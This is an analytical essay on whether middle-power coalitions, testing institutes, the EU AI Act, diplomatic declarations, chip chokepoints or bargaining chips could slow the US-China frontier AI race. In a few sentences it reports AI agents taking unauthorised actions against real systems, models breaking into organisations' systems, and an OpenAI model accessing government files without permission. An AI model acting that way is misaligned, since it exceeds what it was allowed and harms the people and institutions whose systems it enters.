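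The American tone hardened after China set up its own organisation. In August, Reuters obtained a draft letter warning the 35 governments that they could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". One American official summed it up as "you can't have it both ways", according to Outlook Business' *China Or US?*. In October the State Department took much the same position publicly, saying that countries could not be trusted partners while "substantively engaging in initiatives that advance a competing vision for super intelligence", the administration's preferred term for AI (Business Standard quotes the statement in full).

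Washington aimed this at China's organisation, which Kazakhstan had joined in addition to Pax Silica. But the wording doesn't mention China, and the State Department has not defined "substantively engaging" or "a competing vision". A middle-power club might fit the description if it paid for its own frontier model or called for limits on American ones, but probably not if it just shared test results. The vagueness lets Washington decide later what to object to, and governments that depend on American chips may avoid doing anything that could draw an objection.

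In November ten members went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces. They call the protection of sensitive technology and infrastructure a "shared endeavor" and plan five working groups, including one on AI security and one on "pro-innovation policy frameworks". Britain, Japan and South Korea signed but the EU and Germany did not, so American allies are not equally committed. According to a footnote, some participants use "super intelligence" to mean just artificial intelligence, which suggests that the governments did not even agree on the vocabulary.

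### What China offers and what it punishes

China's answer is the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in July 2026. President Xi Jinping presented it as a response to the needs of the "Global South", the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The founders included Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, and the number of signatories later rose to 38, according to the Russian site Klerk.ru.

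WAICO promises shared standards, joint research and help for countries that lack computing power, but its powers are still unclear. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reported that Iran proposed a department for AI ethics at WAICO's first summit in November. China backs its diplomacy with money and free models. AidData, a research group at an American university, counted Chinese grants and loans for projects involving AI in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Business Standard that Beijing has to court third countries, while Washington already has a network of allies.

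China has so far failed to recruit rich democracies to WAICO. No G7 or EU country joined when China set it up, according to The Business Times' *Waico*. In October the news site Rapporteur reported that China had offered the European Commission a seat. A Commission spokesman denied that it had received an official invitation and pointed out that the EU had recently joined Pax Silica, according to the Russian news agency Interfax. The following month China's ambassador in Washington invited the United States to join, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*.

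China would probably welcome a middle-power bloc that loosened American control over its allies. It joined Galileo under similar conditions, and a bloc that used Chinese open models would increase China's influence without requiring much from it. China would have more reason to punish a bloc that supported American restrictions.

China's use of export controls supports this expectation. After Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat near disputed islands in 2010, Chinese shipments to Japan of rare earths, metals that electronics makers need, largely stopped for about two months. Beijing denied ordering an embargo. In October 2025, after the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker, China blocked exports of chips the company had finished in China. Carmakers warned of shortages, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November. The measures worked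 better against the Dutch than against Japan, which found other suppliers and came to depend less on China.

In each case Beijing reacted to a specific decision that affected Chinese interests. Neither government was trying to build a rival technology, so these cases are weak evidence of how China would treat a successful European or Japanese frontier model. They are more relevant to chip controls. Under another proposal before Congress that Foley & Lardner described, the United States would further restrict sales of chipmaking machines and ask the Dutch and Japanese governments to do the same. China has already put trade pressure on both countries.

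China may also share less of its technology. Outlook Business reported that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to some advanced models. If it imposed them, a bloc could no longer count on Chinese models as a substitute for American ones.

### How obstruction would affect the race

Washington tried to obstruct most of the projects that worried it, and usually changed them without stopping them. Symphonie never sold a commercial service, and Galileo moved its signal. A bloc should expect similar treatment, though Washington could withhold chips instead of rockets.

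Denying chips to a bloc that tried to build frontier AI would probably keep it far behind, removing one possible competitor for some years. But the history of Ariane suggests that refusal can also convince hesitant governments to pay for independence. A bloc that survived an American embargo would be less willing to share safety research with the United States or to trust it in talks about limits. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, this sort of hostility makes teams near the front take fewer precautions.

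Obstruction could also start a fight over the supply chain. If the members held back chipmaking machines or materials in return, American developers would slow down too. China would suffer less if its own suppliers could fill the gaps, and it might narrow the American lead. Frontier AI would then advance more slowly, but each country would feel less able to wait because the gap between them would be smaller.

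### Absorption into an American camp

Pax Silica makes absorption the best-supported prediction for the next few years. Washington has tried to absorb allies before, with mixed results. Britain accepted American missiles and West Germany put money into Spacelab, but France refused the joint nuclear fleet and went ahead with the Ariane rocket. Governments seem to have accepted when they got something they could not easily build themselves. Britain and Germany are in this position with AI, because they lack a powerful frontier model and want American chips and data centres.

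Absorption prevents a third pole, but it may not dampen the race. The allies' minerals, electricity, factories and money would support American developers, and Beijing would face something closer to a single coalition. A larger American lead could leave more time for testing, but Helberg has called for a "comprehensive victory" in the AI race, and a government with that aim may use the lead to pull further ahead. Neither Pax Silica declaration limits how capable a model may be or requires developers to test one before release. Allies inside the coalition could try to add such terms, and the working group on AI security would be a natural place to start.

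### Acceleration to stay ahead

None of these projects made the US government speed up its own programme to stay ahead of an ally. It built the Shuttle for its own reasons, and it had already planned the M-code when it objected to Galileo. The closest to an exception was in May 2000, when President Clinton stopped the deliberate degrading of civilian GPS signals. The better free signal weakened the commercial case for Galileo, but Clinton had promised the change in 1996. The major American acceleration of the period came after an enemy, the Soviet Union, launched Sputnik.

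Companies can react differently from governments. In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a more fuel-efficient version of its most popular airliner. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft. After American Airlines placed a large order with Airbus in July 2011, Boeing chose to update its old 737 instead, because it could deliver that sooner. Two of the resulting 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A 2020 congressional investigation found that pressure to compete with the A320neo contributed to Boeing's failures.

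Airbus had been building aircraft for four decades by then and was Boeing's equal, so this is a warning about a bloc that has already caught up. It also suggests that if a bloc took customers from OpenAI or Anthropic, those companies would be the first to feel pressure to speed up, whatever officials in Washington thought of the bloc.

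## Can a coalition slow the race without building frontier models?

A standards coalition trains no frontier models, so it would not add a competitor to the race or take customers from American laboratories. It would have to influence developers it does not control. Its members could set conditions for selling AI in their markets, test models before release, press for international limits, or withhold the machines and materials that AI chips depend on. Middle powers have tried each of these to some extent, with some effect on how developers test and report on their models but little visible effect on how fast developers build them.

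### Rules for selling models in Europe

The EU's AI Act is the main attempt to influence foreign developers through access to a market. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Its developer must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025 and are separate from the high-risk rules that the EU later postponed.

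Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion.

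Such a rule could slow a race because it covers every company that sells in Europe. OpenAI does not fall behind Anthropic by testing for another month if Anthropic has to do the same. For this reason, companies in Gan's model accept delays under a common rule that they would refuse on their own. But a market rule has less effect on a model that a laboratory keeps for its own research, or releases in America first and in Europe later, and little effect on a Chinese developer whose customers are mostly in China.

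Whether the Act changes models sold outside Europe depends on what compliance involves. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) describes a dispute about this. EU privacy law changed practice worldwide because firms rebuilt their data systems to comply and had no reason to run weaker ones elsewhere. Some experts think AI rules work differently, since a developer can sell the same model everywhere and prepare extra documents only for European customers. Others point out that the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, apply to the model itself. Making a different model for each market would cost too much, so developers would sell the European version worldwide. This argument for a global effect is convincing for safeguards that developers train into a model, but not for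 paperwork.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the Code in 2025, while Meta refused. Signatories promise to send the Commission a risk report when they release a model. The Code's effect is hard to judge because several of these companies already had safety policies. Leicht thinks the Act's defenders can point mainly to greater transparency, and he doubts that this adds enough to SB 53, a Californian law on frontier models, to justify the effort. He also predicts that developers will ask the US government for help whenever a European requirement becomes a burden. The Commission's powers are a few months old, so nobody knows whether it would use them against a company that the US government supports.

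The June cut-off made the threat of exclusion less credible. European governments had spent weeks negotiating for access to Mythos, so they would find it awkward to order a similar model off the market.

No other middle power has a comparable law. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, for rules on assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of these four areas, but only 22% of all the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction legally required developers to have their models evaluated. Prohibitions covered uses of AI nearly four times as often as capabilities, so most authorities would have to wait for harm before they could act.

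The survey is a working paper that covers rules up to July 2026 and leaves out defence, but it shows where a coalition could make a difference. If Canada, Japan and Britain adopted the EU's evaluation duty, a developer would give up far more by avoiding all four markets than by avoiding the EU alone. Schwab and colleagues argue that countries can close such gaps in their own laws before they agree internationally on which capabilities to prohibit.

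### Testing models before release

Britain's AI Security Institute, which the government set up in 2023, tests American models before release. Developers take part voluntarily. This testing could slow a race in two ways. The institute may find a dangerous flaw that the company decides to fix before launch. And if all the leading laboratories submit to the same tests, each has some assurance that its rivals are not skipping them.

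Publishing the results could slow the race or intensify it. Knowing that a rival is close behind makes a company less careful in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but makes restraint easier in Fudenberg and Koh's.

The institute has produced useful evidence. In July 2026 it reported nineteen cases, across ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people, according to Schwab and colleagues. Two frontier developers published similar accounts that month. It is harder to establish whether the institute has ever delayed a release, because companies rarely explain their timetables. The institute has less influence over Chinese developers. Anyone can test an open Chinese model after its release, but the developer can no longer recall it by then.

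The arrangement also depends on Washington's goodwill, as Britain discovered. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, it left the institute out of its pre-release testing for the first time. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

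Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the institute until American agencies had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. An American official said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". That is hard to reconcile with de Zoete's statement that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, unless the Americans had tested that model first.

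*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026) reports that the administration had withdrawn the request by 11 October. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes the withdrawal to lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. LBC also says the request is why the institute lacked access to Mythos 5.1, whereas ITPro treats the two as separate setbacks.

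The episode shows how weak the institute's position is, since a single request from Washington threatened its access to the models it exists to test. But Britain recovered that access within about three weeks through ordinary diplomacy. The American objection was also fairly narrow, since officials wanted to check that the models were secure before foreigners received them and did not object to safety testing itself.

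An international network could make testing less dependent on one country's relations with Washington. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its founding members included the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the EU. If the members accepted each other's results, a developer would not have to repeat tests in every country and would have more reason to cooperate. But wider access to a model before release creates more opportunities for it to leak, which would add to the security concern Washington raised.

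Even a strong network could not stop a release under current laws. Schwab and colleagues found that governments had set up almost every evaluation body in their sample without the power to act on its findings. A test changes a company's plans only if the company chooses to respond or another authority can require it to.

### The Call for Control and the Paris Declaration

In September 2026 a group of middle powers asked for stronger oversight directly. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the Call for Control on the 21st, as leaders gathered for the United Nations General Assembly. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) contains three demands:

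- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to trusted evaluation.
- UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

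Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The comparison overstates the Call, which only asks states to explore the idea. As Hindustan Times (2026) pointed out, the Call is not binding and specifies no thresholds.

Twenty-two leaders signed at the launch, representing twenty countries and the European Commission. The countries included Canada, Germany, Australia, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and South Korea did not sign.

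The Call also contains no request to slow down, as The Straits Times noted in *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Earlier that month, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI had all called for slower development, so the middle powers asked the leading companies for less than some of those companies' own chief executives had proposed.

A widely accepted diplomatic norm about when to stop might still affect the pace, because it could change what competitors expect of each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, those expectations sometimes determine whether competitors race. The norm would have to specify a capability that developers can recognise, and the leading developers would have to believe that their rivals would stop there too. The Call leaves the thresholds for later negotiation.

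The text stayed open for further endorsements, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed it. Its most important support came indirectly. On 9 November, President Macron hosted a meeting of governments and companies, where the participants adopted a declaration that lists the Call among the foundations for further cooperation. Britain, France and Japan signed this second text, according to the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed both texts. Most of the other leading candidates for a bloc signed only one:

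| | Signed the Call at its launch | Signed the Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Yes | Yes |
| Germany | Yes | No |
| European Commission | Yes | No |
| Britain | No | Yes |
| France | No | Yes |
| Japan | No | Yes |
| South Korea | No | No |

The Paris Declaration has the advantage that developers also signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The Dutch government names nine countries and nine companies as signatories, while Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counts six countries and ten companies. Google, Meta and the United States did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions.

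The developers promised to disclose their models' known risks and to build mechanisms for shutting the models down, "including during training and internal use". Covering those stages matters because rules on sales have the least effect on them. The governments and developers also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to share information about serious incidents.

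But a developer could keep all these promises without slowing down. The signatories agreed to build an off switch but did not agree on when to use it. Developers need to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements", so a company that already allows some outside testing may not have to change anything. According to Stanciuc, the French safety group Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA complained that the declaration lacked teeth. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or penalties, and that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that countries could oversee models in different ways.

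Some critics think that governments are negotiating new texts to avoid using the laws they have. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch, said that a global agreement would take years while companies carried on. He wants the EU to enforce its existing rules and both the EU and the United States to apply their laws against hacking, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He thinks fines in the billions or prison sentences for executives would soon end the companies' irresponsible behaviour. He is right that enforcement would be faster than a treaty, but it would also require the EU to accept a confrontation with Washington, which a joint statement avoids.

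Britain plans to make AI the main focus of its G20 presidency in 2027, which gives the coalition another chance to agree on thresholds. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that Britain, "noticeably absent" from the Call, could strengthen its position by helping middle powers coordinate. Three days after the Paris meeting, Britain and Norway agreed to work together on AI security and international governance, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

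### Chokepoints in the chip supply chain

Middle powers have much more physical leverage over AI than their share of computing power suggests. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. South Korean companies make most of the specialised memory that AI chips need, Japanese companies supply other essential equipment and materials, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the finished chips.

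If these suppliers stopped selling, American and Chinese developers would keep the chips they already own. Existing chip factories could also run for a while, until their machines needed parts or servicing. A memory shortage would probably affect the supply of new AI chips within months, while a shortage of new lithography machines would take longer to affect it. A lasting cut in supply would slow the growth of computing power, which could delay progress considerably even if no laboratory changed its plans.

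The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California argues that a coalition could prevent the development of superintelligence without every country joining. The coalition would need to control advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. Middle powers have only part of that control. American companies design the leading AI chips and own most of the world's AI computing power, and ASML's most advanced machines contain American parts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains the team's detailed draft, therefore assumes that the United States and China would lead the agreement.

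Governments have used chokepoints before, but to help one side of the race. The Netherlands has kept ASML's most advanced machines from China, and in 2023 the Dutch and Japanese governments restricted sales of other chipmaking equipment after pressure from Washington. These controls made it harder for Chinese developers to catch up. In theory a larger lead gives American developers more time to be careful, but the controls don't require them to use it that way. No middle power is known to have withheld chip equipment from American companies in return for safety commitments.

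Recent European policy makes such a case look less likely. On 2 December 2026, Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, met the heads of eight companies, including ASML, Airbus and Mistral, that had agreed to work together to speed up AI in Europe. "We can win this race," Macron said, according to the Greek news site Enikos. Jetten had signed the Call for Control ten weeks earlier. Both leaders seem to see ASML mainly as a way to get ahead, and few governments would readily give up such a company's sales to slow everyone down.

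### A coalition against superintelligence

The AI safety organisations ControlAI and Conjecture want middle powers to use this leverage anyway. The usual option for a country that cannot build superintelligence itself is to side with a superpower and hope that the winner will respect its independence, a strategy the organisations call the "Vassal's Wager". But a friendly superpower could still lose control of its AI, and its ally would have no say in the precautions. They conclude that most middle powers have an interest in stopping anyone from building superintelligence, including their own protector.

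The agreement proposed by ControlAI and Conjecture would work alongside a verification system such as the one in the draft by Scher and colleagues. That system would limit dangerous research among its members, while the ControlAI and Conjecture agreement addresses the earlier problem of getting reluctant superpowers to join.

Members would first restrict exports of AI hardware and software to countries outside the agreement, and restrict imports of those countries' AI services. The agreement would list the forms of AI research that members consider too dangerous and set a penalty for each. A country that went further would face tighter export controls, then sanctions, a broad embargo and finally economic isolation. Members would act at the same time so that a superpower could not single one out for retaliation. In extreme cases, they could treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack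 and claim a right of self-defence.

The agreement would take effect when its members accounted for at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. Until then, governments could sign without taking on the full burden or provoking anyone much. ControlAI and Conjecture hope that pressure to join would then build on its own, as each new member made it harder to stay outside. If one superpower joined, the other would be almost completely isolated and would have a strong reason to follow.

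The population condition would be harder to meet. If the Commission's signature counts for the whole EU, the original signatories of the Call for Control have roughly a quarter of the world's GDP but less than a tenth of its people. Adding Britain, Japan and South Korea would raise the population share to only about 12%. The agreement would need India, or several other very populous countries, such as Indonesia, Nigeria and Brazil, and most of these have less influence over the chip supply chain.

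Members would also suffer heavy losses. They would lose some of their best export customers and access to American AI services, while those services were becoming more useful to everyone else. Many also rely on American military protection. Leicht describes using the chip supply chain to halt AI development as economically suicidal, and says the plan gives a government no way to back out if it changes its mind. A threatened superpower might also stockpile chips and hurry to build frontier AI before the penalties took effect, which would intensify the race in the meantime.

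ControlAI and Conjecture concede that isolation may not work once a superpower believes that superintelligence is close, because the superpower might accept enormous temporary losses for a chance of total victory. Their plan therefore has to succeed early, while the danger still looks remote to the governments that would have to make sacrifices for it. The proposed right of self-defence is the most worrying part, because it could lead to the great-power war that Rendall and colleagues list among the dangers of the race.

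### Does pressure from abroad backfire?

Leicht objects to any attempt by safety advocates to use middle powers to influence American and Chinese AI development, including this plan. He thinks such attempts achieve little, invite retaliation and damage the cause of AI safety in Washington. He argued this before the June cut-off and the autumn's diplomacy, so later events partly test his view.

On leverage, he argues that no American government would let other countries dictate its AI policy. He also thinks AI has become too prominent for countries to regulate foreign companies quietly. In his view, such rules work best while few politicians are paying attention, because officials can settle the details and companies get used to complying before anyone objects.

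Much of what has happened since supports him. When Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a single set of global principles in September, President Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Neither superpower signed the Call or the Paris Declaration. The request that OpenAI and Anthropic withhold models from a UK agency showed how easily Washington can interrupt even friendly, voluntary testing.

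Other events fit his account less well. Britain got its access back, and two leading American laboratories made promises in Paris that cover their internal use of AI. On 9 October Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents with their models, which is close to one of the Call's demands. The timing does not show that the Call had any influence, because Washington had another reason to act: American companies had admitted over the summer that their models had broken into other organisations' systems.

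Schwab and colleagues reply to Leicht that the published record cannot yet settle the question, because most surveys count AI laws without examining what duties they impose. Their findings help both sides, confirming that middle powers have little binding power over developers but also that most have never tried to get it. The AI Act is almost the only real test, and the Commission has barely begun to enforce it.

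Another reply is that a coalition can prepare for a later crisis. Schwab and colleagues cite a Chatham House analysis predicting that serious global coordination will come only after a cross-border AI crisis, and only where there are existing institutions to build on. If that is right, testing institutes and reporting channels could be worth having even though they change little today. Leicht doubts that a crisis would make the United States accept rules from abroad. A small example of what might happen came in September. In the same week as the Call, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on a government website. He signed the Call, but neither the incident nor the Call produced a binding international rule.

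The risk of retaliation seems to depend on how much a measure would cost American companies. Washington has threatened tariffs in response to digital taxes and regulations, but has mostly treated calls for global AI standards with disdain. Sharing test results would therefore carry a fairly small risk, while fining OpenAI or stopping sales of lithography machines would carry a large one. The riskier measures are also the most likely to slow development.

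Leicht's third objection is about reputation. He says that American safety advocates already face accusations of wanting to import European regulation, and that openly planning to constrain the United States makes treaties harder to achieve. Trump's use of the word "globalist" suggests that Leicht has a point. But the accusation is harder to sustain now that the heads of American AI companies have called for a slowdown. Most of the danger to the movement's reputation probably comes from proposals to coerce the United States, and voluntary testing in London seems unlikely to cause the same offence.

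He also thinks that this work weakens advocates' influence at home, because governments want advice that serves the national interest. He would prefer them to help middle powers defend themselves against the misuse of AI and cope with its economic effects. That could do a lot of good without slowing the race. The twenty governments behind the Call evidently think that international safety rules can serve their interests too, but they gave up very little by signing it. Canada dropped its digital services tax within days of an American threat, which is a better guide to what they might do when they have more to lose.

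## Can frontier capability be built in order to be traded for limits?

The governments behind the Call for Control had little of their own to offer in exchange for limits on American and Chinese AI. One answer is to build a powerful model first and negotiate afterwards. Abecassis and colleagues write that frontier models would be "valuable cards" in future negotiations, and that a partnership could have influence without leading the field. They never propose giving the models up. A true bargaining chip is a capability that a government builds, or threatens to build, so that it can trade it for limits on others. The argument for one has four premises:

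1. Governments negotiate limits with those who have something to limit.
2. A bloc with frontier capability would have something to give up.
3. The bloc would rather have a joint limit than keep the capability.
4. The United States and China would accept limits on themselves in return for the bloc's restraint.

If all four are true, building another frontier model could eventually slow the race. The history of arms control provides some evidence that other countries listen to those that have weapons, but less evidence that countries with weapons will then give them up.

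### Who gets a hearing

The Soviet Union seems to have refused to discuss its cruise missiles early in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which began in 1969. *The Cruise Missile and Arms Control* (Huisken, 1980) reports that American officials concluded Moscow had little reason to change its mind while the United States had no comparable weapon. But having weapons is not always enough to bargain for limits. Britain and France had nuclear forces, and the superpowers still left them out of their treaties.

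The ability to build a weapon can also give a country something to bargain with. *Threatening Proliferation* (Volpe 2018) describes how Australia, West Germany, Italy and South Korea used the possibility of building nuclear weapons to seek military aid and defence commitments from Washington. Japan used it when bargaining for the return of Okinawa. None of the demands Volpe lists was for limits on the American arsenal. An AI bloc that followed their example might accept guaranteed access to American chips and models instead of limits, which would leave the race unchanged.

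### Safeguard and the ABM Treaty

Safeguard was an American system for shooting down incoming nuclear missiles. In 1969 it survived a Senate vote only because the vice-president broke a tie. The Soviet Union wanted the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) to cover missile defences alone, while the United States also wanted limits on offensive weapons. In May 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted each to two defensive sites. They also signed an agreement that temporarily froze the number of offensive missile launchers.

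In this apparently successful trade, the United States gave up something it probably could not have built in full. *Special SALT Brief Notes* (1972), a set of briefing points from that month, concedes that Congress would not approve the full system "under any circumstances". A smaller version with four sites tended to win support only as a bargaining chip. The notes also present it as an advantage that the agreements did not restrict American work on MIRVs, which are sets of warheads on one missile that can each hit a different target.

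Hayes (1974), in *Equality + Bargaining Chips = Arms Race*, finds the same pattern in the Washington naval agreements of 1922. The United States abandoned warships that Congress was unlikely to pay for, Britain scrapped ships that were mostly obsolete, and Japan accepted a ceiling well above the size of its fleet. Such trades can stop a race from getting worse, but they don't show that a government will give up something it badly wants.

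The ABM Treaty came under strain once the United States wanted missile defences again. The National Security Archive recounts that in the 1980s the Reagan administration reinterpreted the treaty to allow work on the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a planned defence based partly in space. The United States withdrew in 2002. Still, the treaty lasted thirty years, and an AI agreement that lasted ten would be a considerable achievement.

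### NATO's dual-track decision

The most encouraging precedent for a bloc is NATO's decision of December 1979. The Soviet Union was replacing old missiles with the SS-20, which was mobile, carried three warheads and could reach deep into Western Europe. In response, NATO agreed to deploy 572 American missiles (108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles) and offered to negotiate limits on such weapons. Deployment would begin in 1983, which gave the talks a rough deadline.

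Huisken points out that the offer also had a domestic purpose, because the governments concerned knew they could not win support for the missiles without it. Even with the offer, the allies were divided. The Netherlands refused to take its share, Belgium said it would review its agreement within months, and West Germany had insisted that at least one other non-nuclear member accept missiles too.

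The threat prompted the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, to make an offer before any missile arrived. In October 1979 he proposed reducing his medium-range forces in the western Soviet Union if NATO deployed nothing new. NATO governments reacted coolly and chose to approve the missiles before giving an official reply.

Talks began in 1981, and President Reagan proposed that both sides give up these missiles entirely. The Soviet Union refused, walked out in November 1983 as the first American missiles arrived, and then moved more of its own missiles into East Germany and Czechoslovakia. Talks resumed in 1985. In December 1987 Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty, which banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The United States destroyed 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846.

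People who credit the deployments note that Moscow rejected Reagan's proposal when NATO's missiles were only planned, and accepted it once Pershing IIs were in West Germany, minutes from Soviet targets. Others credit Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, wanted to reduce military spending, and accepted inspections that earlier Soviet leaders had resisted. In February 1987 he also stopped requiring limits on SDI as a condition for a deal on these missiles. A third explanation emphasises the peace movement, whose protests gave NATO governments a strong reason to keep negotiating.

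These explanations are compatible. The deployments gave the West missiles it could offer to destroy, and Gorbachev was willing to give up more than twice as many in return. Under a different Soviet leader, the same deployments might have stayed in place for decades. The case also shows that a bargaining chip can make a race worse before anyone trades it. Eight years passed between NATO's decision and the treaty, and for the last four, both sides had more missiles in Europe. An AI bloc that had to wait that long would be bargaining over a very different technology from the one it set out to limit.

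### The chip that the United States kept

The United States announced a new long-range cruise missile in 1972, within a month of signing the first SALT agreements. Huisken finds that neither of the two officials most responsible had a convincing military reason for it, and that leverage in the talks was a large part of the motive. Arms Control Wonk's *Cruise Missiles* (2010) explains that Nixon and Kissinger wanted leverage because the Soviet Union was adding ballistic missiles while American numbers were levelling off.

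Huisken tentatively suggests that Moscow ignored the cruise missile until about mid-1974 because it looked like a bargaining chip. As the programme took hold, Soviet officials began to treat it as a real threat. That should have been the time to trade it, but by then Americans were finding uses for it. It could fly more than 2,000 miles, low enough to avoid most radar, and its designers expected it to land within 300 feet of its target. After President Carter cancelled the B-1 bomber in 1977, cruise missiles became the main way to keep older bombers useful. European allies wanted a ground-launched version. Each new use left American negotiators with less to trade.

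SALT II, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979, barely restrained long-range cruise missiles. Each country could arm 120 aircraft with them before it had to give up anything else. The treaty limited deployed ground- and sea-launched versions to a range of 600 kilometres, but only until the end of 1981, and it allowed testing at longer ranges. The United States planned to build 3,400 of the air-launched version, and the Soviet Union was already testing its own. The US Senate never ratified the treaty.

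Hayes explains that this happens because no sensible opponent makes concessions in return for a weapon that its owner obviously plans to scrap. The owner therefore has to fund it, test it and tell the public that the country needs it. After a few years the government has spent a lot of money, contractors, officers and officials have careers that depend on the programme, and some of the public believe the weapon is needed. Meanwhile the opponent starts a programme to offset the first, and the two governments end up trading bargaining chips without reducing anything.

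MIRVs were a bargaining chip that backfired. Hayes argues that the program's momentum carried them into testing during SALT I, after which Moscow would not accept a ban, because satellites could detect a test but could not count the warheads inside a missile. *Diverting the Arms Race* adds that Nixon and Kissinger misjudged how fast the Soviet Union would build MIRVs. Some of SDI's supporters refused to treat it as a bargaining chip. The Heritage Foundation's *Why SDI Is No Bargaining Chip* argued that no conceivable Soviet offer could justify giving it up.

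A bargaining chip can also lose its value because its owner cancels it without getting anything in return. A rival that expects this can wait instead of agreeing to limits. In TIME's *The Detente Dilemma*, Kissinger complains that domestic opposition had cancelled or delayed several American weapons, including the B-1.

The weapons that governments did use as bargaining chips had weak support at home. Congress disliked the Safeguard missile-defence system, and many West Germans wanted the Pershing missiles gone, although NATO's commander argued for keeping them. A bloc's frontier model would probably have much stronger support. Abecassis and colleagues promise members' companies cheap, guaranteed access to the models, and governments stronger armed forces and less dependence on foreigners. Their plan also spreads the work among several facilities, as defence contractors often do to win votes.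 Anyone who had come to rely on the model would object to trading it away.

### The double commitment problem

A government with a bargaining chip must convince others both that it will build if they refuse its terms and that it will stop if they accept. Volpe argues that every technical step towards a nuclear weapon makes the threat to build more believable and the promise to stop less so. He finds that a state is in the strongest bargaining position, a "Goldilocks zone", when it first becomes able to produce the nuclear material for a bomb. Further progress brings diminishing returns.

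Such a zone can arise if, for example, a project costs 500 in total, the finished capability is worth 450 to the bloc, and the limits it wants from others are worth 100. Accepting those limits means abandoning the project.

| Spent so far | Cost to finish | Net gain from finishing | Would it build if refused? | Would it stop if satisfied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | −50 | No | Yes |
| 100 | 400 | 50 | Yes | Yes |
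| 200 | 300 | 150 | Yes | No |
| 500 | 0 | 450 | Yes | No |

Money already spent no longer counts, so finishing becomes more attractive as the project advances. Both promises are believable only when the bloc has spent between 50 and 150. If the finished capability were worth 700, finishing would bring a net gain of 200 even at the start, and the bloc would never prefer the limits. The governments that most want their own AI are therefore the least able to make a believable promise to stop.

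The numbers are invented, and real governments don't have figures this precise. A government that fears losing control of AI might value limits at far more than 100, which would widen the zone. The blueprint gives little sign of such a preference, since it says that only frontier-competitive models will protect members from dependence and weakness.

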